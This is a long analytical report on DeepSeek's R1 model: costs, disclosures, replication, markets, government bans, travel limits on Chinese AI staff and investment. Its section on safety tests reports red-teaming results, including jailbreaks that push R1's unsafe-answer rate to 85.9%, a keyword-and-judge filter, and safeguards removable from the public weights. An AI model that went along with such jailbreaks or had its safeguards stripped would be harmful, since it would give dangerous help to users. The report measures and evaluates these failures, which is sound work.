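Neither table shows what it cost to develop the models. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips in less than two months. Renting that cluster for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $36 million, and the published figure leaves out any work the cluster did in the other ten months. The R1 table omits experiments on smaller models, abandoned approaches and the training of the distilled models. Salaries and payments for data are missing too. V3's fine-tuning also used reasoning examples from an early R1-series model, whose training is not included in V3's total.

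DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that a company with the right knowledge could train a model like R1 for about $6 million. They give little indication of how much DeepSeek spent to acquire that knowledge, and DeepSeek has not published a total.

### What DeepSeek released and withheld

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the distilled models online. It released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter, redistribute and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. V3's licence had been more restrictive. DeepSeek has since described the MIT licence as its standard terms for weights and for inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

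The papers describe two approaches that failed, as well as the training method that worked. In one, DeepSeek tried to reward the model for each step of its reasoning, but could not reliably define a step or judge whether one was correct. In the other, it tried the tree search that Google DeepMind had used for the board game Go, but there are far more possible next steps in generating text than in playing Go. Accounts like these can save a rival months. By comparison, Stoyanovich pointed out, OpenAI had not disclosed the full details of GPT-4's data or training methods.

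In the last week of February 2025, DeepSeek also published some of its infrastructure code. FlashMLA speeds up its memory-saving form of attention on Nvidia chips, and DeepEP moves data between experts on different machines. DeepGEMM handles 8-bit arithmetic, DualPipe schedules work so that chips spend less time waiting for data, and 3FS is a file system for large training jobs. These are working parts of the system described in the V3 report, but they do not include the full program that trained R1. The R1 paper's supplement explains how DeepSeek organised its reinforcement-learning software, though the code released with the paper only runs the model.

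DeepSeek withheld nearly all the training data. It published samples of the questions and examples for R1, and statistics on the rest. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of an index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company no points for identifying its public data sets, its licensed sources, the people who wrote or labelled data, or the program it used to collect web pages. Someone had asked for that program's name on DeepSeek's public code page and received no reply. The company earned points for explaining how it used models to generate data.

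DeepSeek's statements about its training data are hard to reconcile. The supplement describes V3-Base's training text as only web pages and e-books, while a company policy document quoted by Stanford CRFM mentions proprietary data licensed from third parties. Both could be true if the e-books were licensed. The supplement also discloses that some web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not add such material on purpose, a claim relevant to the accusations of distillation that followed R1's release.

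None of these gaps suggests state involvement, and copyright or competition alone could explain why DeepSeek withheld its training data. DeepSeek was also open about its staff. The Nature article names the whole team and lists new affiliations for some who had left, including Peking University and the Hong Kong office of Citadel Securities, a trading firm.

### What others could reproduce

Researchers outside DeepSeek accepted its central idea and built on it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, which hosts R1's weights, reviewed the Nature paper and said the evidence was "fairly clear" that reinforcement learning alone could produce very high performance (Gibney, 2025, *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*). By then other groups were applying the method to existing models and trying to extend it beyond mathematics and code.

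DeepSeek offered its own evidence that the method does not depend on copying a reasoning model. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model that Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1 existed. The trained version scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. But other small models had failed to improve, and DeepSeek advises anyone repeating the work to start with a large one.

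Matching DeepSeek's numbers was harder than confirming the idea. In March 2025, *DAPO*, a paper by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reported that applying GRPO to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at first yielded only 30% on AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 47%. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. It reached 50% after making its own changes, including discarding questions that the model always or never answered correctly, since these produce advantages of zero. Hugging Face had meanwhile started Open-R1, a project to rebuild the missing data and training code.

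The Nature version later supplied many of the missing settings, such as the learning rate and the number of answers per question, including those for the 32-billion-parameter run. It left some gaps, including which questions were used to train R1-Zero. That training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. The supplement lists roughly 88,000 reasoning questions. DeepSeek may have used a different set for R1-Zero, but a group trying to repeat the run would have to guess what was in it.

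Even specialists can misread the recipe. According to the supplement, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it for the third stage. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later version covers R1, instead describes that stage as continuing from the second-stage model. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* gives the background to a critical review of the Nature article. The review also objected to the limited disclosure of training data and the difficulty of reproducing the results.

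### The safety tests

Guo and colleagues rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. That rating is fair for direct questions. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English on subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm, and used a version of GPT-4o to grade the answers. By that measure, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 22.0% for GPT-4o and 9.0% for o1.

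The rating looks too generous once someone tries to bypass the safeguards. DeepSeek combined its questions with 2,232 jailbreaks, instructions designed to trick a model into answering. The share of unsafe responses rose to 85.9% for R1, 30.4% for GPT-4o and 12.1% for o1. On HarmBench, a public test of resistance to harmful requests, R1 scored 35.0% and GPT-4o 72.7%, though DeepSeek attributes much of R1's poor result to requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

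DeepSeek's own service resists jailbreaks much better because it has a filter. The service checks each user's message against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to V3, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. With the filter on, 4.3% of the responses to jailbreaks were unsafe, mostly because the service refused to answer. People who download the weights get no filter unless they build one. DeepSeek recommends that they do and published the instructions it gives V3, but not the keyword list.

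The tests measured how often R1 gives harmful answers but did not measure how much those answers would help someone do harm. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that better reasoning can make dangerous instructions, such as those for making explosives, more practical, and that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. They published this eight months after R1 became free to download.

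## January to April 2025: how markets and governments reacted to R1

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. Investors reacted the following Monday, when Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, lost more market value in one day than any company ever had. Governments began restricting DeepSeek's app that week, while China's leaders treated its founder as an honoured guest.

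### The app and the fall in Nvidia's shares

Most people tried DeepSeek through a free phone app, without downloading any weights. DeepSeek had launched the app on 10 January, and Free Malaysia Today's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) describes it as running on V3, the December model. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimates that people had downloaded it more than a million times by 24 January. Three days later the figure was 2.6 million. Economy Middle East reported that more than 80% of downloads had come in the past week, and that the app had risen from 31st to first in Apple's US store by 26 January.

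Nvidia's shares closed at $142.62 on Friday 24 January, according to California Insider's *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*, and at $118.58 on Monday, a fall of 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), or $593 billion according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Both figures are more than double the previous record for a one-day loss, $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap* reports that the chipmaker Broadcom fell 17% on the same Monday and Oracle, which runs data centres, fell 14%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 3.1%.

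### Whether cheaper models need fewer chips

Nvidia's share price had risen 239% in 2023 and 171% in 2024 because investors expected companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon to keep buying more chips. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 for less than $6 million on H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced capability. Investors worried that if a model close to the best American ones could be trained for so little, these companies might have ordered far more chips than they needed and might soon cut back. Analysts at the investment bank Cantor described this as "fears of peak spending on GPUs".

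This reasoning had two weak points. First, DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run, so investors could not fairly compare it with an American company's whole AI budget. According to Data Center Dynamics, Dario Amodei, the head of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, said that V3 was not as cheap as people thought and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models. Second, the sellers thought mainly about training, but a reasoning model also needs more computing than an ordinary one each time someone uses it, because its answers are so long. Nvidia alluded to this when it praised DeepSeek's work that day as "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", the practice of getting better answers by using more computing while the model runs.

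Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted on 27 January that use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. "Jevons paradox strikes again!" he wrote in the post, which Fortune (2025) reproduced. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons had observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power.

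The Jevons paradox holds only if use grows faster than efficiency. If the computing needed for one answer falls by 90%, total computing halves when people ask for five times as many answers and doubles when they ask for twenty times as many. Nobody knew in January 2025 which would happen, and Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) interprets Nadella's post as a warning against confidently predicting a large fall in demand. Cantor's analysts, however, expected the industry to want more computing and advised clients to buy Nvidia shares.

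Spending on chips has since grown, as they expected. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that. Demand did not shrink as the sellers had feared. Nadella's explanation is harder to confirm, because companies competing to train larger models would have bought more chips even if DeepSeek had never found its savings.

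Nvidia's share price is a worse guide than its revenue. The company was worth about $3.5 trillion before its shares fell in January 2025, and $5.30 trillion on 10 August 2026. Its shares then fell 38% between early October and 18 November 2026 (每日经济新闻, *英伟达自10月高点以来跌幅达38%，超2.2万亿美元市值蒸发*, 2026), leaving it worth roughly $3.6 trillion, almost the same as before R1. But investors had other reasons to sell this time. *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022* (Ehsan, 2026) lists high inflation, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and a board investigation into the chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned the same week.

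### Washington's response

President Trump told House Republicans on 27 January that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". The Hill's *Trump* reports that he also thought it could be "very much a positive development", since American companies might get the same results for less money. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said the release showed that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI safety the week before. Both men were talking about competition, but members of Congress soon turned to espionage and chips.

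On 16 April the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan panel, published *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which calls DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The report says that the app sends users' data to China, that the model covertly censors its answers as Chinese law requires, and that DeepSeek appears to have built the model with stolen American technology. Its summary opens with an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, not the 18 months others claimed. HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report* presents that estimate as the committee's own, which gives it more authority than one anonymous quotation deserves.

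The committee wanted tighter export controls, including incentives for insiders to report violations, and asked the Commerce Department to watch Chinese progress towards highly advanced systems. Its two leaders also wrote to Nvidia's chief executive about DeepSeek's possible use of Nvidia chips, according to Mintz (2025), a law firm. That month the Trump administration began to require licences for sales to China of the H20, another Nvidia chip, which could cost the company $5.5 billion. NYU's *US House Select Committee report accuses DeepSeek of spying* quotes Stoyanovich, who told a different House committee that a "Cold War" over AI would benefit nobody because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better".

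DeepSeek had now attracted the kind of attention that China's supercomputing centres seem to have feared. In its V3 paper, it had named the chips it used and reported how many hours it used them, so American officials could ask where it had got them. They would probably have asked anyway, because the company was so well known.

### The accusation of copying

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A company can do this by sending a rival's API a very large number of questions. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) explains that OpenAI's terms of service forbid distilling its models. Data Center Dynamics, citing Bloomberg, reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had noticed people extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI developer accounts in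 late 2024 and believed the accounts were linked to DeepSeek.

Sacks told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. But when O'Brien and Chan (2025) reviewed the accusations for the Associated Press in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?*, neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed any specific evidence. The House committee's report called unlawful distillation "highly likely", but the press release announcing the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), stated as fact that DeepSeek had trained on unlawfully obtained material.

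DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September, when it denied in the Nature supplement that it had deliberately put OpenAI's answers into V3's training data. The published weights cannot settle the dispute, because they do not show where the training text came from. OpenAI's account logs might settle it, but OpenAI has kept them private.

Even if OpenAI is right about the copying, that cannot explain everything R1 could do. R1-Zero's large gains in mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which it imitated no examples. Copied answers could still have made V3 a better starting point for that training.

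### Restrictions on the app

Governments mostly restricted the app and DeepSeek's website, not the weights. Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) compiled the measures by country, and Oman Observer's *What's going on with DeepSeek bans* gives more detail on Taiwan and South Korea. Several followed later in the year:

| Government | When (2025) | Measure | Stated reason |
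|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | Data regulator blocked the app | Too little information about its use of personal data |
| Taiwan | Early February | Ban for public-sector and key infrastructure workers | National security, censorship, data reaching China |
| Australia | 4 February | Ban on government devices | National security |
| India | Early February | Finance ministry asked staff to avoid DeepSeek and ChatGPT at work | Confidentiality of government documents |
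| South Korea | February | Ministries and police barred the app; regulator suspended new downloads until late April | Security; failure to follow some data protection rules |
| Germany | June | Regulator asked Apple and Google to remove the app | Data safety |
| Czech Republic | July | Ban on all DeepSeek services in public administration | Data security |
| Netherlands | July | Ban for civil servants | Policy on countries with offensive cyber programmes |

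The Italian regulator acted after DeepSeek told it that the company did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law, according to Euronews (2025). DeepSeek was more cooperative with South Korea's regulator, admitting that it had neglected some local rules. People in South Korea who already had the app could keep using it. China's foreign ministry urged Seoul not to "politicize" trade issues and said that Chinese companies obey local laws abroad.

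The United States did not ban DeepSeek nationwide. The Navy and NASA told their staff not to use it, and by mid-February New York, North Carolina, Texas and Virginia had banned it on state-owned devices, as GZERO Media reported. Members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it on federal devices. In April the New York Times reported that the administration was considering penalties that would stop DeepSeek from buying American technology, and was debating whether to bar Americans from its services.

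Most of the stated reasons depend on where the data goes. DeepSeek's privacy policy says it stores users' questions and uploaded files on servers in China. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that Chinese intelligence agencies could obtain this data without the legal process that other countries require. It also notes that DeepSeek's login page contained code linked to China Mobile, a state-owned company banned in the United States. This makes state access plausible, but it isn't evidence that officials have read anyone's conversations.

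People who run the downloaded weights on their own machines send no data to DeepSeek, so that concern does not apply to them. The Pentagon acted on this difference when it blocked DeepSeek's website on its networks but let some staff use the model through Ask Sage, a certified platform that does not connect directly to Chinese servers, according to Channel8's *List of Countries and U.S. Entities That Have Banned DeepSeek*.

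CSIS also objects to the weights themselves, because their safeguards were weak and anyone can remove them. It cites a test by Cisco, the network equipment company, in which DeepSeek's model failed to block a single harmful prompt. DeepSeek's own jailbreak tests later had similar results. But the ban that CSIS proposes, under the law that Congress passed against TikTok, would do little about this problem. It could remove the app from American app stores, but people would keep the weights they had already downloaded.

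### Liang's meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

Chinese leaders noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Liang Wenfeng attended a symposium in Beijing at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the government's draft annual work report. According to Geopolitechs, Liang was the only guest from a language-model company; the others included bankers, a university's party secretary and a champion gymnast. Liang must have been invited before R1 was public, so the invitation was presumably due to DeepSeek's earlier work.

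A week later, on the day Nvidia's shares fell, the state broadcaster CGTN profiled Liang as the founder of a rising start-up. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025) included a picture of him speaking at Li's symposium.

On 17 February, Liang and other business leaders met Xi Jinping at a symposium on private enterprise. The official report, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), was about private business in general. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi*, Xinhua and the state broadcaster CCTV at first named only some of the guests, and a social media account run by the state's China Media Group confirmed that Liang attended. CGTN (2025) identified him in the video footage as the founder of "the latest rising AI star".

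RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, takes Liang's attendance as proof that Beijing had made AI a core part of its national strategy. The guest list is weak evidence for that, since it also included the heads of a car maker and an animal-feed company. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, drew more attention than Liang because he had largely stayed out of public view since late 2020, when the authorities began treating his companies harshly. The meeting signalled support for private companies generally, and DeepSeek was a convenient success to display. The two meetings show that senior officials now knew who Liang was and had a reason to care what happened to his company, but not that the state had begun to direct what DeepSeek published.

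### Whether openness caused the shock

DeepSeek had already published the facts that alarmed investors. The V3 paper of late December 2024 included the training cost, and anyone could download V3's weights. Investors paid little attention at first. Nvidia overtook Apple as the world's most valuable listed company in the week before share prices fell, when R1 was already public. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that keen analysts had followed DeepSeek and scientists knew some of its methods, but people in the wider American debate had not expected its success.

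Openness alone was therefore not enough to cause a shock. Between December and late January, DeepSeek also produced a model comparable to o1, which many people had assumed only American companies could build, and its app reached the top of the charts, where investors with no technical knowledge could see it. The app would have reached the top with closed weights too, because its users needed only a phone. Outside researchers could have tested R1's ability through an API.

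The weights made DeepSeek's claims harder to dismiss. Anyone with enough hardware could run R1, repeat the published tests and measure what each answer cost to produce. They could also rule out that DeepSeek's service was secretly passing questions to an American model, and count the parameters to get a rough check on the training hours. They could not check what investors and Congress most wanted to know, which was the total development budget, the number of chips DeepSeek owned and the source of its data.

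Because R1's weights were public, anyone could confirm that the model worked, so sceptics had to argue about how DeepSeek had built it and what it had spent. If DeepSeek had kept the weights closed but offered the same free app and made the same cost claim, Nvidia's shares might well have fallen anyway, but sceptics could have called R1 a subsidised demonstration.

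## February 2025 to mid-2026: travel limits on AI staff

Eleven days after Liang Wenfeng met Xi Jinping, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Other news organisations reported stricter limits in March 2025 and May 2026. All three accounts relied on unnamed people, and none cited a published order.

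### From advice to required approval

The Journal's report of 28 February 2025 described advice rather than a ban. According to the Reuters summary in Taipei Times (2025), officials discouraged executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went had to report their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. GZERO Media (2025) adds that the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou.

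The Journal also reported that Liang had declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris that February, and that the founder of another major AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing. Liang may not have wanted to go, but the 2024 instruction suggests that officials were already directing founders' travel before R1 made DeepSeek famous.

In March 2025 The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek's executives had recently forbidden some of the employees who develop its models to travel abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. Two other people told the site that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person. According to NDTV and Firstpost, The Information also reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, was holding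 some employees' passports, including those of research and development staff.

Other outlets altered the story as they retold it. The Information wrote that DeepSeek's fame had given it a status "akin to national treasure", but Firstpost wrote that Xi's administration had given it that label. Firstpost and NDTV both wrote that the Chinese government had a say in who could invest, when it was the province that screened investors. In 2026, The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dated the surrender of passports to "March" without giving a year, which makes a measure from early 2025 look new.

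Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that government agencies now required certain AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling overseas. Some engineers at private companies had long had to report foreign trips, but they had not necessarily needed permission. The full text, in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), says that officials had notified start-up founders, researchers and executives, choosing them by their importance to the country and not only by seniority or employer.

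For years, China has limited travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state-owned companies. Bloomberg called it unusual to extend such limits to private firms. Requiring selected individuals to get approval to travel resembles the system for people whose jobs involve state secrets, although Bloomberg did not identify the law that officials were using.

### How strong the evidence is

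Three newsrooms described similar measures over fifteen months, so their reports support each other to some extent. Some individual claims are much better supported than others. The weakest, from the technology site Noqta (2026), is that Zhejiang officials told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek.

| Claim | Basis | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Officials advised AI leaders to avoid the United States | The Journal's unnamed sources; Bloomberg's sources also described a duty to report trips | Fairly high |
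| DeepSeek stopped some staff from travelling freely in early 2025 | Three people who spoke to The Information | Fairly high |
| High-Flyer held some passports | The Information, as retold by NDTV and Firstpost | Moderate |
| Zhejiang officials screened investors | Two people who spoke to The Information | Moderate |
| By May 2026, selected staff at private firms needed state approval to travel | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Moderate |
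| The state ordered DeepSeek's limits in 2025 | Inference from the other measures | Low |
| Officials told headhunters to leave DeepSeek's staff alone | Noqta alone | Low |

Nobody has confirmed or denied the limits. China's State Council Information Office did not immediately answer questions about the Journal's report. The industry ministry, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's account (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). This silence is weak evidence either way, since a Chinese company has little to gain from discussing such an order with a foreign reporter.

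It is uncertain who gave the order at DeepSeek in 2025. The Information attributed it to company executives, and The Decoder described its origin as unconfirmed. Provincial officials were taking a close interest in DeepSeek during the same weeks, so they may well have encouraged its executives. But High-Flyer had its own reasons to keep researchers who had just become famous. By May 2026 there was less doubt, because Bloomberg's sources said government agencies were imposing the restrictions.

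None of the reports gives the number of people covered by the limits. The Decoder put DeepSeek's staff at about 130 in early 2025, so the first restrictions affected a small group at most. Bloomberg could not establish how widely the approval rule applied across the industry, or which roles officials might add. Some of DeepSeek's researchers already could not travel freely, so the 2026 rule may have changed who decided on the researchers' travel more than how freely they could travel.

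### Leaks, recruitment and arrest

Officials reportedly feared that travelling experts would reveal confidential information about China's progress in AI. According to The Next Web, the formal justification for collecting passports is that employees have access to information that may count as a state or commercial secret. A leaked commercial secret hurts DeepSeek itself, so the company might want to hold passports without any prompting from officials, but only the state can decide that something is a state secret.

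A second concern was that foreign companies would recruit the researchers. NDTV reported that the restrictions were meant to keep key employees from leaving DeepSeek as well as to prevent leaks. The company and the government both wanted to avoid losing researchers abroad, though a move to a rival in Beijing could hurt the company as much as a move to California.

The third was detention. According to the Journal, officials worried that the United States might have an executive arrested and use the person as a bargaining chip. Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during Trump's first term. The fear was more than an excuse for control, since members of Congress were about to accuse DeepSeek of using stolen technology and ask how it had obtained its chips.

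These motives lead to different rules. Fear of arrest explains advice to avoid the United States and its allies, and applies most to well-known executives, but it does not explain why an engineer would need permission to go anywhere abroad. The broader rule of 2026 fits better with guarding against technology leaks, which Bloomberg's sources said remained a key policy goal. It also fits concern about recruitment, because a foreign company can interview someone in any country.

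### The sale of Manus

The clearest case of Chinese officials stopping AI executives from leaving the country began with the sale of Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that it had moved its office to Singapore. In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and would shut down Manus's operations in China. Fortune (2026) reports that the Chinese authorities soon said they would review the deal, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology.

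The review began on 8 January 2026, when the Ministry of Commerce announced an assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, both based in Singapore, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and its three sources. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* (2026) reports that they could still travel within China.

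On 27 April the NDRC announced that the office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's one-sentence report, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), gives no reason beyond "laws and regulations". Zhou (2026), a lawyer, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under review rules that took effect in 2021.

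Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). A Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*, defended the order to reverse the deal. Founders of other start-ups could still conclude that moving their headquarters to Singapore would not protect them, since it had not protected Manus.

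Manus said on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete some data that users had generated since 29 December, under Meta's ownership (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). That week the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban. 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* adds that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, and that regulators had promised not to disrupt the business once it had separated from Meta. By September the original founding team was running Manus again (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). In October Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reported that the authorities had lifted Xiao's exit ban and that Manus had raised more than $500 million.

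Unlike the limits at DeepSeek and Alibaba, these bans applied to two named people during an investigation, when Beijing routinely stops people from leaving. Xiao's ban ended after the company had separated from Meta. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel rules were not necessarily linked to Manus. Officials seem to have objected to an American company acquiring a whole team and its technology, and nothing in the reported case concerned what Manus had published.

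### Who invested in DeepSeek

When Zhejiang officials were reportedly screening investors in early 2025, DeepSeek had never taken outside money. It first took some in June 2026, and again that October.

| | First round (June 2026) | Second round (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | 615.5 billion yuan |
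| Largest contributors | Liang, about 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion | Tencent and the battery maker CATL, 10 billion each |
| Share from state-backed investors | 2% | 27% |

People had expected a state fund for the chip industry to lead the first round. Liang became the largest contributor instead, which kept him in charge, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). Most of the state's money came in the second round. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, reports that China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and the financial companies CICC and Citic Securities each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan. The national AI fund added 1 billion, the same as in the first round.

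The state gained little formal control. According to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, the second-round investors have no votes and own their stakes through a partnership that holds 17.265% of DeepSeek's operating company. If state-backed investors supplied 27% of that round's money, they hold about 4.7% of the company through the partnership. The first round worked similarly, except that the national AI fund invested outside the partnership that Liang managed. The fund may therefore have different rights, but its stake was only about 0.25% of the company at the time.

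Investors without votes can still influence a company. DeepSeek has reportedly hired Citic Securities, one of its new state-backed shareholders, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, which regulators would have to approve. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) also describes the market as waiting for the company's commercial results to match its technical ones. The state may therefore have gained better access to DeepSeek's managers, but these accounts don't link any state investor to a decision about what the company publishes. Officials had reportedly influenced who could meet the company's leaders before any of these investors owned shares.

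### Researchers kept publishing

DeepSeek's researchers continued to publish after the company limited their travel, unlike the hackers whom China restricted in 2018. The Nature article on R1 came out six months after The Information's report and was more detailed than the first preprint. It listed new employers for some former team members, so the limits had not prevented everyone from taking jobs elsewhere.

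Chinese companies' work also continued to appear at conferences abroad. A paper by researchers from DeepSeek and several universities won a best-paper award at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in Vienna in July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen team and its university collaborators won one at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, that December. The awards are poor evidence that company staff travelled, because a university co-author can present a paper without them. Both conferences also took place before Bloomberg reported the approval rule.

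The limits probably affected conversation more than papers. At conferences, researchers can ask why a method failed, hear what others are trying next and meet possible employers. Publication records don't show whether these exchanges took place. Finding out would require comparing how many DeepSeek and Alibaba employees attended the same conferences before and after May 2026.

### Why release the weights and keep the people

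Part of what a research team knows is tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for skills that people cannot fully put into words. An experienced researcher may recognise from a few measurements that a training run is going wrong, or sense that an idea is not worth a week of computing time. Researchers also know many things they could easily write down but have not, such as exact settings, abandoned experiments and plans for the next model. Anyone can copy a finished model's weights, but the weights contain little of this knowledge.

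A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University at first failed to match DeepSeek's results but surpassed them within two months of R1's release. A conversation with a DeepSeek engineer might have saved the team some work. Once a model is public, keeping researchers at home may therefore delay a capable rival by only weeks or months.

A rival that hires the people who made R1 can use their judgement on its own next model, while downloading R1's weights gives it only last year's product. DeepSeek also loses any researcher who leaves for an American company, but it still has its model after someone downloads a copy. Liang made much the same argument in 2024, when he explained why DeepSeek could publish its work without losing much.

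Staff may also know where a company got its chips and data, and American officials wanted to learn this about DeepSeek. The Chinese government could let foreigners use the model, and gain prestige and influence from this, while making it harder for them to question the engineers.

Bloomberg points out that travel limits may make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and retain talent, and that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers. If officials list only people who are already important, young researchers have a reason to leave before they need permission. The limits also don't stop anyone from sharing a method over the phone, though surveillance and the fear of punishment might.

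The evidence does not establish that the government planned this combination of travel limits and open release. Provincial officials, company executives and central agencies each appear to have acted at different times, and the government had long restricted the travel of scientists it considered important. It may have extended that practice to AI researchers without ever deciding that weights were safe to release. The combination makes sense only while the government worries more about losing know-how than about what foreigners can do with a finished model.

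## 2025 to mid-2026: more open releases, then closed flagship models

Other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example in 2025. By the end of that year, most of the country's well-known language-model developers had put a strong model online for anyone to download, including one whose chief executive had argued against doing so. In spring 2026, several of them offered their best new models only as paid services. By August, Alibaba and Z.ai, whose switch had attracted the most attention, had published or promised new model weights.

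### How R1 changed the other labs

Baidu made the sharpest turn toward open release when it published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 series in June 2025. Tencent first put DeepSeek's models into its consumer products, then from May 2025 published its own models for images, video and 3D objects, according to Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026). Companies that had only built applications, such as the food-delivery group Meituan and the phone maker Xiaomi, also began to train and release models.

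Within months of R1, three start-ups released open models: Moonshot's Kimi K2 in July 2025, GLM-4.5 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and MiniMax's M2. Moonshot's first Kimi model had been closed, and according to the blog Interconnected, it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Young companies need developers' attention, and free models attract it. ByteDance needed this less because its chatbot app, Doubao, had more than 100 million daily users by December 2025. It published a coding model, a model for operating software and a set of test questions, but kept its main products closed.

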